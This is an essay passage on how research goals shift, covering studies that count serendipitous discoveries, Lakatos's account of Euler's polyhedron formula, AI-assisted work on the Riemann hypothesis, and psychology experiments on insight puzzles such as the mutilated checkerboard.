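Researchers call a useful, unexpected discovery serendipitous. The sociologist Robert Merton collected stories of such discoveries for decades. For *Serendipity*, Yaqub (2016) spent six months in Merton's archive, gathered 118 examples and found hundreds more through the archive's references. He sorted them by whether the researcher was trying to solve a particular problem, and by which problem the discovery solved.

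In what Yaqub calls Mertonian serendipity, the researcher solves the intended problem by an unexpected route. Charles Goodyear had spent years trying to make rubber withstand heat when a mixture of rubber and sulphur accidentally touched a hot stove and became heat-resistant. The accident gave him a new method for the same problem, so anyone who knew what he was after could have recognised the result.

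In Walpolian serendipity, named after the writer who coined the word "serendipity", a researcher working on one problem solves a different one. For example, in 1897 Eduard Buchner was trying to extract proteins from bacteria for immunisation when he discovered that yeast extract without living cells could still turn sugar into alcohol. This discovery founded the study of enzymes. To see why it mattered, he had to know about the question of whether fermentation needs whole cells, which was outside his own task.

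The other two types begin without a definite problem. In Bushian serendipity, the discovery solves a problem that people already have. In 1947 a doctor prescribed a new antihistamine for hives, and the patient mentioned that she had not felt sick on the way to his office. The drug became a remedy for travel sickness. In Stephanian serendipity, the problem turns up later. In 1903 Édouard Bénédictus dropped a flask and noticed that the broken pieces stayed together, because a film had dried on the inside. He found a use for this only when he learned how badly flying glass injured people in car accidents. If he had left his laboratory in between, his successor would have needed a record of the observation to make the connection.

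Yaqub accepts that the borders between his categories are blurred. A chemist discovered saccharin when he noticed a sweet taste on his hands. He was studying sugar in general, which makes the discovery Bushian, but a sugar importer was paying for the research. Fleming's discovery of penicillin is also hard to classify. It is Walpolian if preparing a textbook chapter counts as working on a particular problem, and Bushian if it doesn't.

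### Counting reported accidents

Yaqub's collection cannot show how common serendipity is, because he used stories that somebody had already called serendipitous, and he needed them only to be plausible. Estimating a rate requires starting with a set of discoveries chosen for some other reason and counting how many involved an accident.

*Measuring impact in research evaluations* (2014) reports that Juan Miguel Campanario read 205 commentaries by scientists on their own highly cited papers. In 17 of them (8.3%), the scientist mentioned some kind of serendipity. *Predictable serendipity* (2026) covers more than 750 major discoveries, including all those that won Nobel Prizes, and finds that about one in six involved a reported serendipitous moment.

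*Predictable serendipity* also argues that these moments usually come soon after somebody builds a powerful new instrument, and that other researchers with the same instrument could have made the same discovery. For example, an improved microscope revealed cells, and a better spectrograph revealed the first planet outside the solar system. If this is right, planners can still pay for the instrument and let several people explore with it, as biologists did with microarrays, even if they cannot schedule the discovery. This explanation fits penicillin poorly, because bacteriologists had been using similar plates for about 40 years.

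Hargrave-Thomas, Yu and Reynisson (2012), in *Serendipity in anticancer drug discovery*, examined all 1,437 drugs on the market. They found that serendipity had played a part in discovering 84 of them (5.8%), 31 after an incident in a laboratory and 53 in a clinical setting. Another 263 were chemical derivatives of those 84. Counting both groups, the researchers trace 24.1% of all drugs to serendipity. That figure is a reasonable measure of how much medicine owes to accidents, but a misleading measure of how often they happen, because chemists made the derivatives on purpose.

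### Comparing results with what the money was for

Other researchers have avoided stories of discovery and looked at whether research proved useful for something other than its stated purpose. The best-known attempt came out of a political argument about whether governments should aim research at practical goals. Comroe and Dripps (1974) criticised an earlier study, which had concluded that scientists contributed most when they worked towards a mission. The earlier study's examples came mainly from physics and engineering, and its full report was still unpublished eight years after a summary appeared.

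In 1976, Comroe and Dripps published a study that traced the research behind the top ten recent advances in treating heart and lung disease. According to Speaking of Research's *In defense of "The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science"* (2010), they and their consultants examined 4,000 articles and judged 2,500 of them essential to the knowledge behind the advances. Of the key articles, 41% reported work that had no clinical aim at the time, and 62% reported basic research.

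Grant, Green and Mason (2010), in *From bedside to bench*, tried to repeat the study for the care of newborn babies and concluded that the original study, as reported, was not repeatable, reliable or valid. They then traced the research behind five advances using citation databases instead of experts' judgement, and found that between 2% and 21% of it was basic. They warn against reading too much into these figures, because their method also had serious limitations. Neither study measured how often results were unexpected. The share of basic research doesn't show this, because basic research can go as planned and clinical trials can produce unexpected results.

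Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, examined 153,076 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research. Its institutes mostly cover one disease or part of the body each, and every institute funds the applications assigned to it in order of rank until its money runs out. Applications just above the cut-off are therefore very similar to those just below, and some fields have more applications just above it than others by chance. Azoulay and colleagues used these differences to estimate the effect of extra funding, and found that $10 million leads to about 2.7 more patents by private companies.

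They then compared the disease area of each patent with that of the original funding. They assigned each patent to the disease area of the institute that had funded the most of the research it cited. By their preferred estimates, $10 million produced 1.4 patents in the same area and 2.2 in other areas. The margins of error are wide, and a simpler method gave 2.7 and 2.3, so it is safer to say that about half of the patents were in other areas than that most were. If the cancer institute funds a study of how cells divide in frog embryos, and a company uses the results in a treatment for ageing tissue, the patent counts as a spillover, even though the researchers may have expected all along that their work would be useful outside cancer.

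The largest measurement comes from *Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024). The NIH labels each grant with an average of about six categories, which name diseases, conditions or areas of research. Aslan and colleagues trained a program on the summaries of labelled grants, then used it to label the papers that resulted from those grants. This gave them 1.25 million grant-paper pairs from nearly 91,000 grants.

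In 70% of the pairs, the paper had at least one category that the grant did not. Merging similar categories, such as the two for tobacco, lowered this to 58%. But only 13% of the papers shared no category with their grant, or 11% after merging. To check the program, two experts classified 38 pairs by hand using a different system of diseases. They agreed with the program on 18 of the 19 pairs it had marked as unexpected and on 15 of the other 19.

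### Why the percentages differ

These figures range from 5.8% to 70% mainly because the studies measure different things. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues would count penicillin as an accident, along with every later drug that chemists derived from it. But if Fleming had held an NIH grant to study staphylococci, a paper on a mould that kills them would probably have shared a category with the grant, so it would not have been among the 13%. Aslan and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem, noting that a result that looks unexpected from the text may not have surprised the investigators or anyone else in the field.

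None of these studies directly counts how often researchers re-plan. Researchers can change a project's subgoals ten times, and the project can still end in the category where it started. Dunbar could record such changes because he was present, but he observed only four laboratories.

Counts of accidental discoveries also depend on how people tell the story afterwards. The immunologist Caetano Reis e Sousa complains in The Scientist's *Can science still afford serendipity* that papers and talks imply a very logical line of work, which would hide accidents. Other stories exaggerate the accident's role. Merton thought many of his anecdotes were exaggerated or legendary, and he wrote himself reminders to check them, most of which he never resolved. Yaqub cites Ørsted's compass needle as a discovery made before there was a problem for it to solve, although researchers had long been looking for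 such an effect.

Many discoveries are partly accidental, so they can't be counted simply as accidental or not. *Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?* applied fixed criteria to the history of these drugs and found few purely accidental discoveries. More often, a chance observation, usually in laboratory animals, led to deliberate research in patients. Penicillin followed the same pattern over a longer period.

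A more basic problem is that all these percentages are based on successes. Nobody knows how many bacteriologists threw away a plate like Fleming's. Yaqub mentions that many scientists had operated on African frogs before Michael Zasloff noticed that their skin contains a substance that kills microbes. Without a count of missed accidents, we can't say how often following up an oddity leads to a discovery, which is what a planner would want to know.

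One missed result did come to light, because the same laboratory later found it by accident. In the early 1980s Barry Marshall was trying to grow a spiral bacterium from the stomachs of patients with gastritis. He thought it belonged to a group that grows within two days, so for months the laboratory discarded any plate that showed nothing after 48 hours. Then the plates were left in the incubator for five days over an Easter weekend, and the bacteria grew. They turned out to cause most stomach ulcers. The 48-hour rule was sensible and easy to follow, but following it meant discarding the plates that would have shown it was wrong.

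### Discoveries from planned programmes

Planned searches have also produced major drugs. Before the First World War, Paul Ehrlich looked for a chemical that would kill microbes without killing the patient. His team tested one preparation after another, and the 606th became Salvarsan, the first effective drug for syphilis. Gerhard Domagk tested dyes in a similar way and showed in 1935 that one of them cured streptococcal infections. *Why Do Antibiotics Exist?* describes Salvarsan and Domagk's dye as the leading drugs of the first two classes of antibacterial treatment, and both were in use before penicillin. In the 1940s Selman Waksman's laboratory in New Jersey screened soil microbes and found streptomycin, the first antibiotic to work against tuberculosis. A search like Waksman's might well have led to antibiotics even without Fleming's discovery.

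Ehrlich's plan for finding Salvarsan fixed everything except which compound would work. People have called even this discovery serendipitous, because he could not have predicted which preparation would succeed and knew little about how it worked, but he knew what result he was looking for. He could give an assistant the next compound and a standard test, and the assistant did not need to understand the previous 605. Surprising results therefore did not require anyone to change the plan.

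The NIH figures also give little reason to think that research aimed at a goal is less fruitful. About 35% of grants for research on a particular disease led to patents, compared with 30% of the others, according to *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017). Aslan and colleagues found that grants answering a specific request from the NIH were about three to five percentage points more likely to produce a paper with at least one unexpected category, although they had expected such grants to produce fewer unexpected papers. The difference is small and may not be causal, but it fits Yaqub's argument that serendipity is not in itself a reason to prefer undirected research. Buchner, Goodyear and Marshall were all working on definite problems when their accidents happened, and the accidents were useful because the three men were free to act on them.

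## Euler's polyhedron formula and changing definitions in mathematics

Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian philosopher of mathematics, argued that mathematicians often don't know what they will have to prove, even after they have stated a conjecture. If he is right, their goals can change without chance events like the weather and the stray spore that Fleming depended on. His book *Proofs and Refutations*, published in 1976, two years after his death, is a dialogue between a teacher and a class about a formula for solid shapes. As the students attack and repair a proof, they keep changing the statement they want to prove and the meaning of the words in it.

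### The formula and Cauchy's proof

A polyhedron is, roughly, a solid with flat faces. If it has V corners (vertices), E edges and F faces, the formula is

V − E + F = 2.

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. In 1750, while looking for a way to classify polyhedra, Leonhard Euler noticed that the same calculation gives 2 for other polyhedra. His proof had gaps.

The teacher in the dialogue presents a later proof by Augustin-Louis Cauchy, which treats the cube as hollow and made of thin rubber. Cutting out one face lowers F by one, so the proof must show that V − E + F = 1 for the rest. The rest, stretched flat on a table, becomes a small square inside a large one, with their corners joined, and 8 − 12 + 5 = 1. Diagonals are then drawn until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same, and for the cube it is 8 −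 17 + 10 = 1.

The last step is to remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal eliminates either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face, so the number of vertices minus edges plus faces stays the same. For the last triangle, that number is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and restoring the missing face gives 2.

A student soon finds a mistake. Removing a triangle from the middle of the network removes only a face, so the total falls by one. The teacher replies that the triangles must be removed from the outer boundary in a suitable order. This changes the method but not the theorem, and someone given only that step to check could have found and repaired the fault.

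### Solids that break the formula

Other students then describe solids for which the formula itself is false.

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube with a cubical hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Square picture frame | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Two tetrahedra sharing an edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 |

The hollow cube has twice as many vertices, edges and faces as an ordinary cube. Joints at the corners of the picture frame divide its front and back into four faces each, and eight more faces line the outside and the hole. A tetrahedron is a pyramid with four triangular faces, four vertices and six edges. Two tetrahedra that share an edge also share the two vertices at its ends.

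Mathematicians had published all three solids by 1832. Simon Lhuilier thought of the hollow cube after seeing opaque crystals inside transparent ones in a friend's mineral collection, so even in geometry an anomaly could come from looking at a physical object.

### How each response changed the theorem

A student called Delta refuses to count these solids as polyhedra and calls them monsters. He had accepted that a polyhedron is a solid whose surface consists of polygons. To exclude the hollow cube, he now says that a polyhedron is the surface itself, which makes the hollow cube two polyhedra, one inside the other. To exclude the joined tetrahedra, which have four faces meeting at their shared edge, he requires exactly two faces to meet at every edge. To exclude the picture frame, he adds that through any point in space there must be a plane that cuts the polyhedron in a single polygon, which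 no plane through the middle of the frame's hole does.

Lakatos calls this monster-barring. The wording of "V − E + F = 2 for all polyhedra" is unchanged, but the statement now covers fewer solids. A classmate points out that Delta could eventually define a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the formula, in which case nothing could refute his theorem, but nobody would learn anything from it.

Another student, Beta, accepts the strange solids as polyhedra but lists them as exceptions, so his theorem covers all polyhedra without cavities, tunnels or "multiple structure". He cannot tell whether the list is complete, so he restricts the theorem to convex polyhedra, in which a straight line between any two points of the solid stays inside it. The formula holds for these, but the restriction excludes other polyhedra that also satisfy it. If you cut a small cube out of one corner of a large one,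 the result isn't convex, but it has 14 vertices, 21 edges and 9 faces, and 14 − 21 + 9 = 2.

The teacher asks where the proof breaks down. Cauchy assumed that any polyhedron can be stretched flat once a face is removed, but a picture frame can't be. The teacher makes this assumption, or lemma, a condition of the theorem, which now covers every polyhedron that meets it. This includes the cube with the missing corner again and excludes all three counterexamples.

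The same treatment works on the next counterexample, a large cube with a small one standing in the middle of its top. Here 16 − 24 + 11 = 3, although the surface can be stretched flat. The formula fails because the top of the large cube is a ring around the base of the small one. A line from the inner boundary of the ring to the outer one doesn't cut the ring in two, so drawing it adds an edge but no face. The teacher adds another condition to exclude such faces.

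A picture frame without joints, whose front and back are each a single ring, has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces. The formula holds, since 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, but the frame violates both conditions and the proof fails for it. Someone who only counted vertices, edges and faces would have found nothing unusual, which is why he had to go back to the proof.

Delta, Beta and the teacher know the same counterexamples but choose different next steps. Delta wants to keep the theorem as it stands, Beta wants to be safe, and the teacher wants to know why the formula is true. A newcomer could have found the counts of vertices, edges and faces in a written record, but would still have needed to know which of these goals the class had.

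Later mathematicians also changed the question from which solids give 2 to what they could learn about a surface from the number. For a closed surface with g holes through it (a ring has one) and no ring-shaped faces, V − E + F = 2 − 2g. The jointed picture frame therefore gives 0, and the hollow cube gives 4 because it has two separate surfaces that give 2 each. Around 1900, Henri Poincaré replaced the rubber sheet with tables that record which vertices belong to which edges and which edges belong to which faces. This turned the proof into an algebraic calculation, an example of the representational change that psychologists have studied in individual problem solvers.

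### Objections to Lakatos's account

Lakatos invented this conversation. He rearranged the history into a debate and put the actual events in footnotes, where the order is often different. In the dialogue, the characters retreat to convex polyhedra after a series of counterexamples, but Adrien-Marie Legendre had proved the formula for convex polyhedra in 1794, before the counterexamples appeared. Lhuilier published his counterexamples at about the same time as Cauchy published his proof, not in answer to it. Textbook writers then ignored them for years. Johann Hessel found the same exceptions in 1832 and learned of Lhuilier's paper only after submitting his own.

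So the dialogue is evidence that changing a theorem can be a reasonable response to a counterexample. Unlike Dunbar's tapes of biologists, it doesn't record how people actually worked, so it can't show how often mathematicians work this way. The real changes took most of a century and involved many people who never met, none of whom stayed with the problem throughout.

Lakatos had another example, where the order of events fits better. In 1821 Cauchy published a proof that if a series of continuous functions converges, its sum is also continuous. Niels Abel pointed out exceptions in 1826 and restricted himself to a kind of series for which he could be sure of the result. In 1847 Philipp Seidel went back to the proof and found a hidden assumption about how evenly the series approaches its limit, now a standard condition called uniform convergence.

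We cannot conclude from two examples that most mathematics develops this way, and in some famous cases the statement never changed. Pierre de Fermat wrote down his Last Theorem around 1637, and Andrew Wiles proved the same statement in the 1990s. The Riemann hypothesis is a more useful comparison because the people and the AI system that worked on it in 2026 left accounts of how they chose their steps.

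### A statement that stayed the same from 1859 to 2026

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in a paper about the number of primes below a given size. He used the zeta function, which begins as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and can be extended to complex values of s. Apart from the well-understood "trivial zeros", its zeros all have a real part between 0 and 1. Riemann supposed that this real part is always exactly ½, so that these zeros all lie on one "critical line". The positions of the zeros determine how far the frequency of primes can deviate from its average.

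Riemann gave up on proving the Riemann Hypothesis after a few quick attempts. He wrote that a proof seemed "unnecessary for the immediate goal of my study" (quoted on the web page *Proposed (dis)proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof was for him a subgoal he could drop, but later mathematicians made it a research question in its own right.

They also set themselves the easier subgoal of proving that as many of the zeros as possible lie on the line. Lamzouri (2026), in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, summarises the results. G. H. Hardy showed in 1914 that infinitely many zeros lie on the line, Atle Selberg proved in 1942 that a positive share of them do, and Norman Levinson raised the proven share to a third in 1974. By 2020 it was about 42%.

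### How an attempt on the hypothesis produced a different theorem

In the summer of 2026 Jarred Sumner, who is not a mathematician by training, asked an unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to attack the hypothesis directly. He left every mathematical choice to the model, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). An appendix to the resulting paper, *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Alpöge and Furman, 2026), says that Claude found and wrote the argument and the two named authors checked it.

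In a first session, Claude generated more than 600 approaches and had each one reviewed. It kept 106 as consistent fragments, none of which was even a partial proof. A second session began in early August, with the record of the first on disk. Sumner urged Claude to take "a big leap of faith". Claude replied that the fragments it had kept were known theorems, restatements of the hypothesis, numerical checks or near-tautologies, and that confidence would not turn them into a proof.

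Over the two sessions, Claude sent out about 60 agents, copies of itself with their own tasks. Each had to write out its reasoning and name the first step it could not justify. Each also had to test its idea on functions that resemble zeta but for which the hypothesis is false, because an argument that also worked for those functions had to be wrong.

One agent, E2, had to find an upper limit on the number of negative eigenvalues of certain matrices. A matrix is a table of numbers, and its eigenvalues summarise its effect. E2 found that this approach gave no useful limit, so it counted the positive eigenvalues instead.

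Suppose there are N zeros in some range. The eigenvalues of the matrix add up to about N, and their squares add up to about 4N/3. By a standard inequality, at least N² ÷ (4N/3) = 3N/4 of the eigenvalues must be positive. Each zero on the critical line supplies at most one positive eigenvalue. Zeros off the line come in pairs, and each pair also supplies at most one. If there are p such pairs, at most N − p eigenvalues are positive, so p is at most N/4. The pairs then contain at most half of the zeros, so at least half are on the line.

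This beat the record of 42%, which had taken many decades to reach, and the Claude instance in charge expected the new result to be wrong. It sent the argument to three reviewers who did not see one another's work, and told each to look for a particular kind of error. They found none. The next morning a fresh agent read E2's output and found a sharper inequality, which gives 2 − 4/3 = 2/3 instead of 1/2. After ten independent checks, the model judged that the argument needed a human expert.

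E2 was never responsible for the research question, which did not change for it. E2 changed the subgoal itself during a narrow task that took three and a half hours in all. A newcomer working from a written record made the improvement to two thirds. Both facts support dividing research among short-horizon workers, at least where a result can be checked without knowing how it was reached.

However, an agent that reported only on the upper limit would have followed its instructions and returned nothing. The Claude instance in charge also had to recognise that a theorem about proportions was worth pursuing even though the project had a different aim. Thirty of the 60 agents pursued approaches that failed. Alpöge and Furman offer the appendix's lessons tentatively because they come from a single case.

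The discovery did not make it feasible to prove the hypothesis itself. Methods of this kind cannot get past about 68% without more information about the zeros, so a planner who kept using them to raise the percentage would soon have had to stop.

Lamzouri, a number theorist in France, read Claude's proof and looked for a simpler one. He started from the theorem that Claude had proved, not from its failure to prove another, so Live Science's *This is what happened with Claude and me* is slightly misleading in presenting this as a failed AI attempt that led to a human breakthrough. He replaced the matrices with a single inequality about functions and recovered the same percentages. His version also gave two new results, including that at least 88.76% of the zeros are on the line, simple (occurring only once), or both.

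He told Live Science that Claude was like someone who brings big machines to an archaeological site and extracts the treasure, while people dig carefully because they want to know how it got there. His paper is dated 19 days after the one it simplifies. An expert could therefore choose a good next step from the published record without having been present, as Chain did with Fleming's paper.

### What Alpöge steered and what Claude did

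On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length his account of how they found the approach. The account starts from a simpler problem, a version of the hypothesis for function fields, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Mathematicians had proved this version long ago. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, constructs a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every point to be counted. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If it is zero m times at each point, there can be at most D/m points, so a larger m gives a better limit.

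The difficulty is that whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these repeated zeros. Alpöge had seen two quite different ideas, one of them new, used in a simplified setting, and he steered the work towards a situation where they might combine. The timeline accompanying his statement runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. On 20 October the pair settled on a sum that singles out the primes and their powers.

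They then considered using theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, with each lift imitating one more repeat of a zero. Claude suggested chaining together √X lifts for a sum of length X, a number that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. By then the argument had moved into a field in which he says he has little mastery, and he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

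Alpöge chose the direction and recognised which partial results belonged together, while Claude supplied most of the technical steps and some of the decisive ideas. The theorem stayed the same while the subgoals changed over those weeks. Anyone could read OpenAI's result, but Alpöge had planned since his student days to attempt the problem and had learned every tool he thought might be useful. That helps to explain why he saw a use for the result.

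It is harder to say how much the project needed Alpöge. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, because an exceptional mathematician guided it for months. Sumner's sessions seem to support this, since Claude failed without expert guidance. But those sessions were shorter and took place before OpenAI's result, so they don't isolate Alpöge's contribution. Other AI results needed much less guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), citing Quanta Magazine, reports that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

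Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors. It also explains why the theorems, as written in Lean, match what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis.

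That explanation is necessary because Lean checks a proof against the definitions its users supply. If Delta had defined a polyhedron in Lean as anything that satisfies the formula, his theorem would have passed. Mathematicians had long agreed on the definitions used in the Riemann hypothesis, so Alpöge and Claude could change their approach freely and still know what would count as success.

### The first proof and the right one

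A correct proof may not be the end of the work. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the published version of a July 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao starts with the goal of solving as many unsolved problems as possible and finds that he has to restate it four times (Tao, 2026). He first adds that somebody must verify the solutions, since people produce many wrong ones. A proof can be verified without anyone understanding it, so mathematicians must also be able to communicate it clearly. They must then digest and accept it, and finally build it into the standard theory of the field.

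At that last stage, a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". Mathematicians state it as generally as is natural and connect it to neighbouring results. Tao considers this stage the slowest and most valuable, and the least suited to optimisation by AI. Euler's formula reached it when the exceptions became cases of the general formula V − E + F = 2 − 2g. Lamzouri's paper did part of this work for the theorem on two thirds of the zeros within weeks.

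Tao would not publish a result until its authors could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, so by his standard the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is true but incomplete. He also wants authors to describe their false starts, which help others absorb a proof. The appendix on Claude's sessions with Sumner describes them in unusual detail, including 600 failed approaches and an agent that was looking for something else.

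People began to rework the November proof at once. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, with Claude, rewrote it in about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein used three AI systems to write a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory. The 22 November draft reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements in classical terms but does not prove any of them outright.

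A planner can delegate the search for a shorter proof, since anyone can count the lines and Lean will reject a mistake. There is no such test for a proof that explains why the hypothesis is true. According to McBurnett, Alpöge thinks that mathematicians still lack the right concepts for such a proof and that any real difficulty is a sign of a poor setup. If so, anyone looking for that proof may have to change the definitions, as Lakatos's students did, even though the statement from 1859 is now settled.

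## The mutilated checkerboard and problems solved by seeing them differently

Mathematicians took most of a century to change what they meant by a polyhedron, but someone solving a puzzle can change how she describes it within minutes, so psychologists can observe the change as it happens. They call it representational change when someone solves a problem by describing it in new terms instead of searching further in the old ones. They have studied it with puzzles such as the mutilated checkerboard, which the philosopher Max Black published in 1946.

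A checkerboard has 64 squares. If you cut off two diagonally opposite corner squares, 62 remain. A domino covers two neighbouring squares. Can 31 dominoes cover all 62?

No arrangement of the 31 dominoes covers the 62 squares, though people usually begin by looking for one because 31 × 2 = 62. Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so if the missing squares are white, the board has 32 black squares and only 30 white ones. Every domino covers one square of each colour, wherever it lies. After 30 dominoes, only two black squares remain, and the last domino cannot cover both because black squares are never neighbours.

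### Kaplan and Simon's four boards

A planner could settle the question for this one board without the colours, by giving each worker a different arrangement of the first few dominoes and asking whether the rest will fit. The intact board has 12,988,816 coverings, so people would find this tedious, but a computer can do it. The result wouldn't settle the question for a 10 × 10 board, whereas the colour argument works for every board with an even number of squares on each side.

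In 1964 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed the puzzle as a test for programs that prove theorems. Logicians later showed that proofs using resolution, a standard method, grow exponentially in length with the size of the board. The proof can stay short if the program is allowed to introduce new variables, much as a person introduces colours.

Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon, one of the two makers of KEKADA, studied how people find the colour argument in *In Search of Insight* (1990). They gave each person one of four boards: a blank grid, a grid with coloured squares, a grid with the words "black" and "pink" on alternating squares, or a grid with "bread" and "butter" instead. People who got stuck received hints. Those with the bread-and-butter board solved the puzzle about twice as fast as those with the blank grid and needed fewer hints, and the other two groups came in between.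 People tend to ignore the colours on a checkerboard because they are used to them, but "bread" and "butter" are unexpected, so people wonder why the words are there. *Insight into the ten-penny problem*, a later study of a coin puzzle, cites this result as evidence that making the crucial feature conspicuous helps people find a solution.

Kaplan and Simon concluded that finding a new representation is itself a search, through possible descriptions of the problem instead of possible moves. There are too many descriptions to try them all, so the solver needs something to narrow the choice, such as a conspicuous feature, a hint or relevant knowledge. They also found that looking for what stayed the same across failed attempts helped. On the checkerboard, for example, anyone who places 30 dominoes will always have two squares of the same colour left over.

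One graduate student worked on the puzzle for 18 hours and filled 61 pages with notes without solving it. If those pages included drawings of his best attempts, every drawing contained the clue, even if the squares were uncoloured, because a square's position determines its colour. A newcomer could have found the clue in the drawings, unlike the trout's missing fins.

A newcomer might have found another way to describe the puzzle. The mathematician Shmuel Winograd proved the same result without colours. The top row has seven squares, and horizontal dominoes cover an even number of them, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must cross from the first row to the second. The same reasoning gives an odd number for each of the seven pairs of neighbouring rows, so the total number of vertical dominoes is odd. Counting by columns shows that the number of horizontal dominoes is odd too. The total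 number of dominoes must therefore be even, but covering the board's 62 squares would take 31.

Critics have objected that a theory of search among representations is hard to refute, because its supporters can explain any success by saying that the solver found the right representation. Kaplan and Simon's experiment partly meets this objection, because they designed the boards to make the crucial feature easier or harder to notice. Results from chess players, who already think about the colours of squares, also fit the theory. In *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019), chess experts solved the puzzle more successfully than other people but had a weaker feeling of sudden discovery.

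### Getting stuck and getting out

The psychologist Stellan Ohlsson explained why people get stuck on puzzles they know enough to solve. The solver describes a problem using the knowledge it brings to mind. If no solution is possible under that description, she runs out of things to try and reaches an impasse. She can get out by changing the description, which brings different knowledge to mind and suggests new moves.

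*The Penny Drops*, a study of cryptic crosswords, lists Ohlsson's three ways of changing how a solver represents a problem. In elaboration, the solver adds something she had left out, such as the colours of the checkerboard's squares. In re-encoding, she interprets something differently. For example, a prisoner whose rope is half as long as he needs divides it in half, ties the two parts together and escapes. The story makes sense once the solver takes "divides it in half" to mean that he split the rope lengthwise. In constraint relaxation, the solver drops a restriction that she had imposed on herself. For example, a gardener cannot plant four trees at equal distances from one another on flat ground, but he can if he puts one on a mound in the middle of the other three.

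Günther Knoblich, Ohlsson and two colleagues tested part of this account in 1999 with false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks. The task was to make each equation true by moving one stick. In VI = VII + I, moving a stick from the VII to the VI gives VII = VI + I. People find this fairly easy, because in ordinary arithmetic the numbers can change.

III = III + III is much harder. The solution is to take the upright stick from the plus sign and lay it flat beside the other, which turns the plus into an equals sign and gives III = III = III. This puzzle is harder because the solver has to give up the assumptions that only numbers change and that an equation has one equals sign. It doesn't need a longer search, since both puzzles require moving one stick and there are few to choose from. Knoblich and colleagues predicted which puzzles would be harder and how much solving one would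 help with another, and their four experiments agreed with the predictions.

However, people don't always go from search to impasse to insight in order. *Problem solving stages in the five square problem* recorded people's moves in another matchstick puzzle and found that most of them went back and forth between searching and being stuck. They were no more likely to report being stuck when their moves suggested they were. A planner who relies on workers to say when they need help may therefore hear from them at the wrong time.

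### Whether solvers know they are getting close

Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, asked people to rate how close they were to a solution while they worked. Every 15 seconds the solver heard a click and marked a three-centimetre line that ran from "cold" to "hot". Some of the problems were insight puzzles like the one about the rope. In one, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake on day 60, and the solver has to say on which day they covered half of it. The answer is day 59, but someone who has not seen why may have made no visible progress towards it.

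The first experiment compared insight puzzles with multistep puzzles and had usable data from 19 people. The second compared insight puzzles with school algebra and had usable ratings from 39 students. In the last minute before a correct answer, ratings rose gradually on the algebra problems but hardly at all on the insight puzzles. The average correlation in the second experiment was 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means that when one problem of each kind is compared, the algebra ratings rose more steeply only about two times in three.

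Before starting, the students had also ranked five problems by how likely they were to solve each one, and estimated their chances.

| | Insight puzzles | Algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Share of problems they expected to solve | 59% | 73% |
| Share they solved | 34% | 55% |
| Correlation of their own ranking with success | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Correlation of the group's success rates with success | 0.77 | 0.60 |

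The students could not tell which insight puzzles they would solve, but the whole group's success rates predicted this well. A planner with such statistics could ignore the worker's opinion and set aside time based on how others had done. These statistics don't exist for a new research problem, because no one has solved it before.

An earlier experiment by Metcalfe is even less encouraging. On 78% of the puzzles that people solved correctly, their ratings had risen by no more than one point out of ten before the solution. Ratings climbed more steadily when people were about to give a wrong answer. A manager who funded people reporting steady progress would sometimes have funded those heading for a wrong answer.

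This is a problem for any scheme that, like MONA, has an overseer judge work before it is finished. If a solver's feeling of progress stays flat until the end, an overseer who relies on it has no reason to prefer the last minute of work before a solution to any other. But Metcalfe and Wiebe asked only the solvers, and did not test whether an expert observer would have judged progress better. An expert who knew the colour argument would certainly recognise counting black squares as a useful step. The finding also doesn't contradict Carlsmith's hope that people can recognise a good idea they could not have had themselves, since almost anyone can see that the colours settle the matter once someone mentions them.

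Metcalfe and Wiebe admitted that they had no clear criterion for choosing insight puzzles, and proposed that flat ratings of closeness to a solution should define insight in future. Ratings would then be flat on every insight problem by definition, and a planner would learn only afterwards that a project had been an insight problem. Flat ratings are also not universal. In *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (2016), which Metcalfe co-wrote, 51 people tried to work out how magic tricks were done. They were right more often when they said the answer had come by insight, but their ratings of closeness did not differ between insight and non-insight solutions.

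### Insight as ordinary search

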